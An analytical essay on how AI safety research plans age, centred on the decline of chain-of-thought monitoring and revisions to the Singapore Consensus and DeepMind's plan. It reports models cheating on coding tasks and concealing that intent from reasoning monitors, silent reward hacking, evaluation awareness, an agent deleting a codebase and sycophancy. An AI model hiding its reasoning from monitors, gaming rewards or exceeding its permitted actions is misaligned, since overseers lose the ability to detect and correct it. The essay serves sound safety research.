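*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. First, the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each word. If a model has 100 layers and a problem requires 500 steps, each depending on the last, the model can't finish in a single pass, so it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Second, models had trouble keeping information out of their reasoning,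 even when told to.

Developers reward a reasoning model for its final results. Pachocki also argues that if they never reward or punish the reasoning itself, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki acknowledges that a model may not write down a bad tendency that it can act on without reasoning. But much of a reasoning model's additional ability comes from its reasoning, which people can read.

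OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users, mainly because showing it would have put the company under pressure to make the reasoning polite and presentable. OpenAI also wanted to stop competitors from training their own models on it.

The first results from monitoring models' reasoning were good. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied an OpenAI reasoning model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Their monitor, the weaker model GPT-4o, caught 95 percent of the cheating when it could read the reasoning, but only 60 percent when it saw just the actions and outputs. A supervisor can therefore be weaker than the model it supervises, which research on scalable oversight had been trying to achieve by more complicated means.

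In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and several other organizations recommended monitoring models' chains of thought. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), called this a "new and fragile opportunity" and asked developers to track how monitorable their models were.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, proposed three ways to measure this:

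- Change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and check whether the reasoning reveals that the hint affected the answer.
- Choose a problem that has only a few possible solution methods, and check whether the monitor can tell which one the model used.
- Check whether the monitor can predict a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated.

Their score multiplies the share of true cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 90 percent and clears 80 percent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. Most of the models they tested were fairly easy to monitor, and longer reasoning generally helped. They also found that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not noticeably reduce monitorability.

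### Penalizing bad thoughts

Baker and colleagues tried to train a model not to think about cheating by lowering its reward whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. The model cheated somewhat less, but most of the cheating continued. It stopped writing about its intentions, so the monitor could no longer detect them. The penalty applied to the text, and changing the text was easier than giving up cheating that earned reward.

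Google later found the same effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61 percent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent during the run, so the penalty had not made the model more honest. If the number of hacks grew in proportion, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the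 model discussed hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence, though it comes from a single pair of runs.

Companies have repeatedly and accidentally broken the rule against grading a model's reasoning. OpenAI discovered that it had graded some models' reasoning during training. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have made them much harder to monitor. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* broadly accepts this conclusion. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80 percent of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* mentions that Anthropic also accidentally trained on reasoning, and suggests this as a possible reason why Anthropic's models used to have more control over their reasoning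 than OpenAI's.

### Three reasons for the decline

In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring had been OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work, but that the company's ability to rely on it was "progressively diminishing".

Reasoning is no longer separate from everything else a model writes. o1-preview reasoned privately before answering. Today's agents also use tools and exchange messages with people and other AI systems while they work. If an agent sends a plan to a person or another AI system, the plan is part of its reasoning, but developers also have to supervise it because it could be rude, false or dangerous. Training on such messages can affect the rest of the agent's reasoning.

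The second is that models are becoming better at manipulating their own reasoning. To measure this, researchers ask a model to solve a problem while following an instruction about how to write its reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't follow such an instruction probably can't disguise its reasoning either. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported low scores in March 2026, but scores have since risen. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-6 Astra 60.9 percent.

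OpenAI may not have been the first company with this problem. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had even more control over its reasoning, but nobody noticed when it came out because the test did not exist yet.

The third is that models can do more without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that Astra could solve, without written reasoning, mathematics problems that would take a person about 30 minutes, well above the trend for earlier OpenAI models. The exact figure is doubtful because the institute had little time for its tests and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. But the increase is consistent with OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which found that models reason better without written steps as they become better at predicting text. Developers want models to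 predict text well, so they can't easily avoid this effect.

The study also found that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over its reasoning, whereas OpenAI had reported in March that reinforcement learning reduced this control. The study uses two imperfect proxies: how well a model performs without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. OpenAI nevertheless concludes that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

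People disagree about how much of the decline was avoidable. Astra uses a small amount of "recurrent depth", which means running some layers more than once before producing a word. This relaxes the limit that forces a transformer to write down its steps. OpenAI attributes the decline to the model's greater intelligence and says the design change had little effect. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that the drop is too large for greater intelligence alone to explain, and that chain-of-thought monitoring is unlikely to last another year unless developers find a way to improve it. OpenAI's study lists some design changes that can improve unwritten reasoning, so it is reasonable to suspect recurrent depth, but no public evidence shows how much it contributed. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that asked developers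 to report such changes.

Only 14 months passed between that paper and Pachocki's essay. MIRI worked on its theoretical agenda for about ten years before moving on, and the problems did not change in that time. Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on how companies build and train their models, and companies change their methods several times a year. A finding about one generation of models may be false for the next, as the two opposite results on reinforcement learning suggest.

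Monitoring is still useful because OpenAI's monitors read a model's actions along with its reasoning, and most of the worst things an agent could do require visible actions. Reasoning matters most when the actions look normal, and *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail in those cases. One example is evaluation awareness, where a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, so its actions look normal.

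### Proposed repairs

Developers could use more computation to make their models easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and its reasoning is easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computation in total, so a company that chose it would be at a disadvantage unless its competitors did the same.

Another option is to train models to be monitorable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes three ways monitoring can fail: the reasoning may omit the relevant information, it may contain the information in a form nobody can understand, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from information that is clearly stated. The paper treats missing information as the most urgent problem because no monitor can recover what the model never wrote. Its training method made models easier to monitor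 in several settings, including models whose monitorability had already declined.

This approach abandons the rule that developers should not train a model's reasoning directly. Penalizing bad thoughts encourages a model to reveal less, and the new training is meant to encourage it to reveal more, but both train the same written reasoning. A model might learn to write reasoning that satisfies the monitor in training but is less honest elsewhere. The paper leaves open whether the gains would survive further training, or models becoming more capable without written reasoning.

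Pachocki hopes to learn more about how different training objectives affect models' reasoning, and to combine reading that reasoning with monitoring models' activations. He mentions "confessions", in which a model reports separately on whether it broke any rules. In the version that OpenAI published in 2025, training rewards the report only for honesty, so admitting to a violation does not reduce the model's reward for its original answer. The company is also looking for ways to reverse the increase in models' control over their reasoning. Researchers in a separate field assume that a model may be untrustworthy and limit what it can do, so that safety depends less on tests and readable reasoning.

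OpenAI has no replacement ready. In its report on Astra, the company wrote that if the decline continued, it would probably soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misaligned behavior. It called the model's own alignment the main safeguard. But developers judge whether a model is aligned largely by testing it and reading its reasoning, so doubts about these methods extend to that safeguard. Pachocki expects general progress in AI to be increasingly limited by how far developers can trust their monitoring.

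## How recent agendas are revised from one edition to the next

Chain-of-thought monitoring became much less promising within 14 months, and plans that rely on methods like it soon need revising. Authors often revise an agenda by publishing new work under a different title, which makes it hard to see what they gave up. Revisions to the Singapore Consensus are easier to follow because its 2025 and 2026 editions share a structure. Google DeepMind's 2025 plan has no second edition, but it lists its assumptions, so anyone can check them against later events.

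### Two editions of the Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) divides technical safety research into three areas. Risk assessment is estimating how likely and severe a harm is, development is building a system that behaves as intended, and control is monitoring the finished system and intervening when something goes wrong. The second edition (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) keeps all three and adds societal resilience, which means preparing society for the harms that prevention fails to stop. The table shows the main changes.

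| Topic | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Societal resilience | One paragraph under control | A fourth area with three headings |
| Monitoring how AI spreads and who uses it | Under control | Under societal resilience |
| Reading a model's chain of thought | Under interpretability | Under control |
| Evaluation awareness | A passing mention | An entry under evaluations |
| Open-weight models | Part of robustness | A heading of their own |
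| AI agents | Scattered entries | Two headings on design, one on institutions, and a companion report |
| Guaranteed safety by design | A heading of its own | Part of quantitative verification |
| Science of measurement, editing models, deliberately flawed test models | A heading each | No heading |
| Corrigibility and agent foundations | An entry under control | No entry |

Most of the fourth area is material moved from elsewhere in the agenda. The 2025 edition classified monitoring users, tracking AI chips and identifying agents online as control. The new entries include one on AI systems that companies use internally before anyone outside sees them, and one on institutions for agents, such as reputation systems.

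Song and colleagues mentioned evaluation awareness at the end of a more theoretical paragraph on corrigibility and agent foundations, where they noted that models behave differently when they infer that they are in a simulation. A year later, evaluation awareness had its own entry, and the rest of the paragraph, which covered much of MIRI's old agenda, was gone. Bengio and colleagues explain their additions but not their omissions, so readers can't tell from the deletion whether the omitted problems are solved or dormant. Dormant is much more likely, since nobody has announced a solution.

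Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and retrain it to remove its safeguards. In 2025, Song and colleagues reported that a few dozen training steps on harmful data were often enough. By 2026, the best methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge withstood several hundred steps. The two figures come from different studies, so they are only a rough sign of progress, and several hundred steps is still little work for a determined attacker. Leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data looks more promising. In one study cited in the 2026 edition, filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to retraining as methods applied after pretraining.

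Bengio and colleagues kept some topics but changed their opinion of them. In 2025, they wrote that mechanistic interpretability offered a unique way to assess what happens inside a model, but in 2026 they found it unclear whether the newer techniques had any practical advantage over simpler ones. They also became more critical of scalable oversight, warning that it could help companies build systems too capable for people to monitor.

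Bengio and colleagues add that nobody has verified the AI systems used for oversight. This matters more than it did in 2025 because developers now use AI for much of their internal safety testing and supervision. The 2026 edition recommends basic measurements of this trend, such as how research effort divides between people and AI, how often AI subverts its instructions, and whether automated safety work keeps pace with automated capabilities work.

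The companion report, which is closer to a handbook of good practice than to a research agenda, sets out ten principles for managing agents. Under "least privilege", for example, an agent gets only the access it needs, and under "interruptibility", people can stop it while it is running. Developers already have good tools for some of the principles, but keeping large groups of interacting agents stable is still a research problem.

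### Incidents as reasons for research

Bengio and colleagues begin their discussion of each area with a list of developments since the first edition and the research needed in response. In cybersecurity, they cite Anthropic's report that attackers had used its model for largely automated hacking in 2025, and the much greater hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. In response, they call for harder tests of such abilities and faster ways to repair vulnerable software. They also cite an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025 as a reason for sandboxing agents.

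An incident can change the meaning of an existing entry, as happened with sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. The first edition warned that a chatbot trained for approval might pander to its users' opinions. The second keeps this sentence and follows it with cases of psychosis and suicide. It also mentions that OpenAI's tests in April 2025 reportedly missed excessive sycophancy in GPT-4o, which affirmed some users' unhealthy behavior, including self-harm. One new priority is therefore quick, broad testing for risks that developers haven't thought of.

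However, Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could probably have prevented some of the recent incidents. Researchers had predicted certain problems and known how to reduce them for years, but companies had too little incentive to act. For sexual abuse images, they describe the science as fairly mature and adoption as the main obstacle. Such an incident is a good reason to change a company's practices or the law, but a weaker reason to change a research agenda, because the open scientific questions remain the same.

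### What consensus drafting leaves out

In 2025, a committee of eight drafted a research agenda and sent it to everyone attending a one-day conference in Singapore on April 26. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part, and the organizers revised the draft several times in response to written and spoken comments. The Singapore AI Safety Institute (2025) announced the agenda on May 8, calling it "a living document" and inviting further views.

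The second edition followed a similar process, with a steering committee of 14 and a two-day meeting in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. This breadth is the document's main strength, because a judgment shared by researchers at competing companies in rival countries is unlikely to reflect one company's interests.

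A text that so many people can accept is less useful for choosing between problems. Bengio and colleagues report a high level of agreement on what belongs on the list, but acknowledge that contributors disagree about how to rank the items. A funder who can pay for only a few projects from this long list would learn that tamper-resistant models, agent identities and harder hacking tests all matter, but not which to fund first. The 2025 edition could only give the range of expert opinion on whether people will lose control of AI, from implausible to likely.

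*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 experts and leaders to rank security problems separately by importance and by cost-effectiveness. A national strategy for deterring attacks on AI companies came first for importance, while a public collection of security tools and guidance came first for cost-effectiveness. Sharing information about incidents ranked high on both lists, in second and sixth place.

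A small group can tilt a ranking. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, and standards for red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this at length, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias. The Singapore Consensus lists its contributors' employers but has no comparable account of their interests.

### Google DeepMind's assumptions in late 2026

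Shah and colleagues based Google DeepMind's plan on five assumptions about how AI would develop, and said what each one meant for their research.

| Assumption | Consequence for the plan | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress continues to come from learning and search with more computation, more data and better algorithms | Prefer safety methods that fit today's way of training | Holds so far |
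| AI does not stop improving at human level | Use AI to help supervise AI | Well supported |
| Timelines are uncertain, but very capable AI is plausible by 2030 | Prefer methods that developers can apply at short notice | Still open |
| Automated research could make progress accelerate | Hand more safety research to AI | Partly supported |
| Abilities do not jump far ahead of computation and research effort | Test safety methods on each generation and repair them | Mostly holds, with an exception in cybersecurity |

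The first assumption would be wrong if progress stalled or a different approach to AI took over. Shah and colleagues thought their plan would still work after a stall, because the danger would also grow more slowly, but they thought a new approach would force them to start again. Neither has happened, though there has been a smaller change. The plan postpones work on "goal drift", in which a model's goals change while it reasons, partly because current designs can do only limited reasoning in sequence. GPT-6 Astra's recurrent depth relaxes that limit slightly, so goal drift may be the first postponed topic that needs attention.

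For the second assumption, Shah and colleagues relied mostly on evidence from narrow systems, such as the best chess program, which had a rating of 3643, compared with 2882 for the best human player ever. The evidence is now much broader. AI systems have proved mathematical results that experts had failed to prove for decades, and Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that language models outperform PhD-level experts at helping with laboratory protocols in virology.

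The third assumption is so cautious that little could refute it before 2030. Its practical consequence, a preference for methods that fit today's models, is easier to judge. Such methods are quick to apply but can stop working when the models change, as has begun to happen with chain-of-thought monitoring. Shah and colleagues knew that this preference had drawbacks and considered slower work, such as agent foundations and formal methods, worth funding, but they left it out of the company's plan.

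For the fourth assumption, they drew on a model of economic growth in which r is the number of times software efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, then doubling its efficiency also doubles the research effort. Each doubling then takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more if r is below 1. The best data, from computer chess, gave an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. At that value, if twice the effort means research goes twice as fast, each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the one before. The median estimates for four other fields were above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin.

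METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier supports the idea that AI speeds up research. It can't show that r is above 1, because the model assumes a fixed stock of chips, while leading companies keep adding more. The model also leaves out the computation that experiments use, so its growth forecasts are too high.

The fifth assumption allows for sudden gains if they are moderate, rare and confined to narrow skills. According to Bengio and colleagues, new models abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent. This was a large jump in a narrow skill, so it doesn't refute the assumption. But Shah and colleagues expected a model with one sudden gain to lack the other skills needed for serious harm. That is less reassuring in hacking, because finding vulnerabilities is a large part of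 the work.

They also relied on releasing models step by step, because users often discover abilities that the developer missed. Companies now use their most capable models internally first, so users discover these abilities later, when the models may already have helped build their successors.

The plan's strategy against misuse is to block access to dangerous abilities, which works only if those abilities appear in models that a few companies control. This premise, which is outside the list of five, looks weaker. Shah and colleagues worried that someone might combine several harmless components into a dangerous system. The more immediate problem is that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only 3 to 12 months, so blocking access to a closed model may keep dangerous abilities out of reach for less than a year.

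Developers can also no longer rely on the simplest argument that a model is safe, that it lacks the ability to do serious harm. By 2026, several had reported that their tests could no longer rule out a high risk of misuse in biology or cybersecurity. They now have to show that their safeguards work, which is harder.

### Successors to the older plans

Google DeepMind has expanded its 2025 plan without replacing it. In June 2026 it published an "AI Control Roadmap" for the agents it uses inside Google and introduced it in *How we’re securing internal systems against increasingly capable and imperfectly aligned AI* (2026). The roadmap treats these agents like employees who might betray the company. The roadmap also allows for the possibility that the alignment problem may never be fully solved, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026).

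The 2025 plan already used the comparison with a disloyal employee to describe its second line of defense, in case training failed to produce an aligned model. The idea now has its own 35-page report. A month after that report, Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, still called the 2025 plan the best place to read their team's overall vision, but added that the team now concentrates more on getting safety methods into Google's products and systems.

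Anthropic's recommended directions of January 2025 are harder to trace because they shared no set of assumptions, but some lasted. Song and colleagues drew on the list for the first Singapore Consensus, including the suggestion to study how models develop personas, or stable characters. In the 2026 edition, persona research is part of a new entry on the "cognitive science" of AI models. Anthropic's interpretability team published new priorities in December 2026, but these cover only one part of the earlier list.

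"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" is the oldest of these plans, and its main headings still hold up well. In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues sorted their problems into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Systemic safety included using machine learning to defend computer systems and to help institutions make better decisions, so part of what the Singapore Consensus made a fourth area in 2026 was already on the 2021 list. Robustness is also far from solved. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which people found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in use. But broad headings last partly because they commit researchers to little. "Robustness", for example, can cover an image classifier confused by fog as well as a chatbot tricked into explaining how to commit a crime.

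### What drives revision

Authors most commonly cite new capabilities as the reason for a revision. The rapid spread of agents in 2025 led directly to the companion report, because companies wanted to use agents but did not trust them enough. Incidents often prompt revisions too, as with sycophancy, but they mostly raise the priority of problems that researchers had already listed.

New capabilities and incidents seldom remove items from a research plan, but failed experiments can. The clearest case is Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders, which led the team to give research on them lower priority. Inconclusive results can also matter. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite Apollo Research's test of Claude Opus 4.6 to argue that all future evaluations must account for evaluation awareness.

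Funders can change a plan by withdrawing money, as ARIA did when it cut parts of its Safeguarded AI program, or, less obviously, by adding it. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. The grant makes up about a fifth of the fund, which is worth more than £27 million. OpenAI says that it has no influence on which projects are selected and that its money only allows more of them to go ahead. But the fund supports fields such as complexity theory and cryptography, so a larger fund sustains some slow, theoretical work that company plans tend to leave out.

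Staff departures are the hardest cause of revision to isolate. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team after Sutskever and Leike left, but Leike's complaint about a shortage of computing power suggests that the departures may have been as much a result of the company's changing priorities as a cause.

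## How to measure how far a plan has aged

Comparing editions shows what a plan's authors changed, but most safety agendas have only one edition, and authors seldom explain why they dropped something. To judge how much of an older plan is still useful, researchers can sort its components, test its assumptions, consult yearly surveys of the field, count citations, compare the plan with real accidents, or check whether it predicted anything new. These methods can give conflicting results for the same plan.

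### Coding the components

The most direct method is to split a plan into its components and label each one solved, absorbed, superseded, dormant or live. Social scientists call this kind of sorting "coding". Readers can use the resulting table to calculate, for example, what share of the plan is still live.

Coders should decide what counts as evidence before they start, or they will tend to pick a verdict and then look for support. Reasonable rules might be:

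- Solved: someone has published an answer to the question as the plan posed it, and later researchers rely on that answer.
- Absorbed: developers use the method in their ordinary work, under any name.
- Superseded: the coder can name the approach that replaced the component, or the premise that turned out false.
- Live: the question is open, and at least two independent groups have published work on it in the past two years.
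- Dormant: the question is open, and a search under the old name and any newer ones finds less work than that.

The thresholds are arbitrary. With a limit of ten years instead of two, impact measures would count as live. The results also depend on how finely the coder divides a plan. "Reward hacking" is a single live component, but a coder who splits it into its causes and remedies gets more than a dozen separate verdicts. This makes it risky to compare the share of live components in two plans.

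### Ten remedies for reward hacking

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016) lists ten possible remedies for reward hacking. The list suits this method because the remedies are short and separate, and the paper states a limitation for most of them. The verdicts below only illustrate the procedure. A proper study would need a second coder and a systematic search of the literature.

| Remedy | Meaning in 2016 | Evidence since then | Status |
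|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reward functions | Turn the reward into an agent that hunts for undeserved high scores | New work on debate in 2025 and 2026 | Live |
| Model lookahead | Penalize an agent for planning to tamper with its reward | It needs a separate planning model, which language models lack | Superseded |
| Adversarial blinding | Train the agent so that it can't learn how its reward works | Developers can hide grading code, but few seem to train for ignorance of it | Dormant |
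| Careful engineering | Test and verify the system, and isolate the agent from its reward | Sandboxes and software tests are routine | Absorbed |
| Reward capping | Limit the maximum reward | Arb Research lists work on AI that settles for a good enough result | Live |
| Counterexample resistance | Protect learned rewards from inputs that fool them | Work on attacks and on overoptimized reward models continues | Live |
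| Multiple rewards | Combine several measures of the same goal | AI graders add up scores from checklists | Absorbed |
| Reward pretraining | Train the reward function before the agent starts learning | RLHF uses a reward model trained this way | Absorbed |
| Variable indifference | Stop the agent from trying to influence certain things, such as its reward function | Utility indifference remained a partial solution | Dormant |
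| Trip wires | Leave a weakness on purpose and watch whether the agent exploits it | Developers test models in situations that tempt them to misbehave | Absorbed |

None of the ten is solved, which is unsurprising because they were partial remedies for reward hacking, which is still a problem. Amodei and colleagues called them preliminary and thought fully solving reward hacking would be very difficult.

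Reward pretraining has probably had the most influence, because RLHF depends on it. Amodei and colleagues warned that a reward function fixed in advance can't keep learning, which might create new weaknesses. Six years later, Gao and colleagues measured one such weakness. They showed that true quality falls if a model optimizes a fixed reward too far.

The use of trip wires has also spread. In one test of o3, for example, the model had promised not to use a restricted tool and then found that its task required it. Amodei and colleagues expected that a sufficiently capable agent might "see through" a trip wire and avoid it while doing less obvious harm. Researchers now study this problem under the name evaluation awareness. Coders should record methods and problems separately, because trip wires have been absorbed into practice while their main weakness is still an open problem.

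The limits noted for some other remedies also still apply. Capping the reward can discourage a robot from pursuing an unlikely but enormous payoff, but it can't stop the robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. A coding test that gives one point for passing is capped, yet models have learned to cheat on such tests. Amodei and colleagues noted that when several rewards are combined, some bad behavior might exploit all of them at once. Researchers have since tried groups of reward models, which are among the outputs listed in the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024). A single AI grader that scores 20 items on a checklist is more vulnerable, because one misunderstanding can affect every item.

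Model lookahead can penalize an agent for planning to tamper with its reward, even though the tampering would earn it high reward afterwards. Amodei and colleagues compared this to how a person would enjoy an addictive drug after taking it but doesn't want to become an addict. The nearest modern equivalent is to penalize a language model for writing in its reasoning that it plans to cheat. When Baker and colleagues tried this, the model mostly stopped writing down its plans but kept cheating.

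### Agreement between coders

Several of these verdicts are debatable, so two people should code the components independently and compare results. The share of verdicts on which they agree is a misleading measure, because two people who guessed would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of components on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder uses each status. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

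A second coder might disagree with the table about three remedies. They might mark reward capping as absorbed because they consider pass-or-fail tests a form of it. They might mark adversarial blinding as live because Arb Research describes work on making models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, possibly including knowledge of their own safety controls. And they might mark model lookahead as dormant because nobody has shown that it couldn't work in some other kind of AI.

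| Status | First coder | Second coder | Chance that both choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed | 4 | 5 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Live | 3 | 3 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Dormant | 2 | 2 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| Superseded | 1 | 0 | 0.1 × 0 = 0 |
| Solved | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coders agree on 70 percent of the remedies and would agree on 33 percent by chance, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.55, which is moderate agreement by a common rule of thumb. But ten components are too few for a reliable figure, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to almost 1. At the same rates of agreement, the coders would need about 80 components to narrow the interval to 0.15 on either side of the estimate.

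The disagreements are often more useful than the number because they reveal gaps in the rules. The dispute about reward capping is over whether a practice counts as absorbed if developers adopted it for another reason. For adversarial blinding, the coders have to decide whether an idea survives if people mostly use it on a different problem.

Kappa also treats all disagreements as equally serious. It matters little whether a funder believes that model lookahead is dormant or superseded, but a funder who believed that a live problem was solved might stop paying for research on it. Two coders can also agree perfectly and both be wrong, especially if they come from the same research group and share its opinions.

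### Dating the assumptions

An assumption audit checks a plan's premises instead of its methods. The auditor lists every claim about AI that the plan depends on, notes when the authors relied on it, and decides what observation would show it was false. The auditor then looks for that observation and works out which parts of the plan depend on the claim. The audit produces a list of premises and, for each one that failed, the date it failed and the parts of the plan that its failure affects.

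Google DeepMind's 2025 plan makes this easy because it states five assumptions and their consequences. Most plans leave some premises unstated, so the auditor has to infer them. Arb Research inferred the premises of what it calls "iterative alignment", an approach with no founding text that routinely adjusts models' behavior in training. The table compares three of those premises with evidence from late 2026.

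| Inferred premise | What would count against it | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress is generally smooth | A sudden jump in a dangerous ability | Mostly holds, with an exception in cybersecurity |
| Training for good behavior also prevents bad behavior | A model that behaves well where developers trained it and badly elsewhere | Anthropic produced such a model in an experiment |
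| People can read models' thoughts to some extent | Models that can hide or skip written reasoning | Much weaker since GPT-6 Astra |

An audit is most useful if someone writes it before the premises fail. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* warned that the safety properties of language models were "not set in stone and might be lost". Its examples included that training had not previously involved much reinforcement learning and that models' written reasoning was still at least partly faithful. Reinforcement learning became central to training almost immediately, and by September 2026 OpenAI was losing confidence in its ability to monitor models' reasoning.

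The inferred premises are a weak point because a plan's supporters may never have accepted them. A false premise also doesn't always ruin a plan. For example, OpenAI's researchers expected in 2022 to use narrow systems for alignment research, but companies now use general-purpose models. This makes the plan more dangerous, though still feasible.

Experts sometimes disagree about whether a premise is true. *Big Picture AI Safety* describes interviews with 17 AI safety experts in 2023 and early 2024. Seven of them thought the first human-level AI would be roughly a language model with some changes, while four expected something quite different. An audit at that time would have had to mark this premise as unresolved, although most plans already depended on it.

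### Yearly censuses

A census records at regular intervals what researchers are working on, so later readers can see which topics appear and disappear. The main one for this field is Arb Research's Shallow Review, published every year since 2023. The first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, criticized the field for having "nearly no ratchet", meaning that people shared no record of which ideas others had abandoned or renamed, or why.

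Each entry covers a "research agenda" in a loose sense, which can span many papers and organizations. An entry typically gives a short summary, the reason the work might help, some of the people involved, a rough estimate of how many people work on it full-time, recent publications and published criticism. For the 2025 edition, the compilers gathered more than 3,000 links, made a first selection with a language model and then went through the links by hand. Ten friends reviewed the draft, and the compilers asked 50 specialists to quickly check their own areas.

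Lists of inactive work seem to be the best evidence that a plan has aged, but they contain mistakes. In 2023, *Appendices to the live agendas* listed ideas that "seem to be dead", including debate, iterated amplification, logical inductors and impact measures. Major experiments on debate appeared the next year, and in 2025 Arb Research gave debate its own entry among active topics. The 2023 list also included quantilizers, which choose at random from the best actions instead of always taking the best one. The 2025 edition has an entry for "mild optimisation", the broader idea behind quantilizers.

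Some of these errors result from the choice of unit, because a program at one organization can end while a few people elsewhere keep working on its questions. The 2024 edition lists MIRI's agent foundations work as inactive but adds that some of the people were still working on alignment elsewhere. In 2025, agent foundations appeared as a topic again, no longer tied to MIRI.

The compilers say they spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two hours in 2025, and they describe themselves as non-specialists in almost all of the subject matter. They use only public information and admit that they mostly capture work that researchers can easily turn into a paper.

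The records also contained errors. In a comment on the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a reader reported that three publications by the company AE Studio had working links but invented titles. The entry also listed a critique that did not seem to exist, with only a placeholder for a link. The reader suspected that a language model had made up the titles and the critique. The compilers had used language models to extract details from web pages, although they said they watched the results closely. Anyone who uses such a census should follow the links before counting the entries.

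Changes in method make editions of the Shallow Review hard to compare. The number of links rose from about 200 in 2023 to 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. The Shallow Review explains that "We looked harder and the field has grown", and puts the field's growth at about 20 percent a year. At that rate, 300 links would have become 360 in 2025, so most of that year's increase probably came from a more thorough search.

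They also split some agendas and merged others that year, so a topic can disappear from the list even if no one has stopped working on it. Another researcher might draw the boundaries differently. A postdoctoral researcher at CHAI, Stuart Russell's research center in Berkeley, wrote *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025) and warned that it was probably biased toward the areas they knew best.

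One method is to count each year how many agendas address each problem on a fixed list. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) does something like this with Dalrymple's 2023 list of core problems. It counts 24 agendas that might help with the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six for corrigibility. These counts depend on the compilers' guesses about what each agenda could achieve, and an agenda with one researcher counts as much as one with a hundred. But repeating the count every year would show which old problems were losing attention.

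### Counting papers and citations

Citations are cheaper to collect than expert judgments, and anyone can repeat the count. The usual summary is a half-life, the time it takes for a paper's yearly citations to fall by half. If a paper receives C₀ citations in one year and C₁ in a later year, t years apart, and the decline is steady, then

half-life = t × ln 2 / ln(C₀ / C₁)

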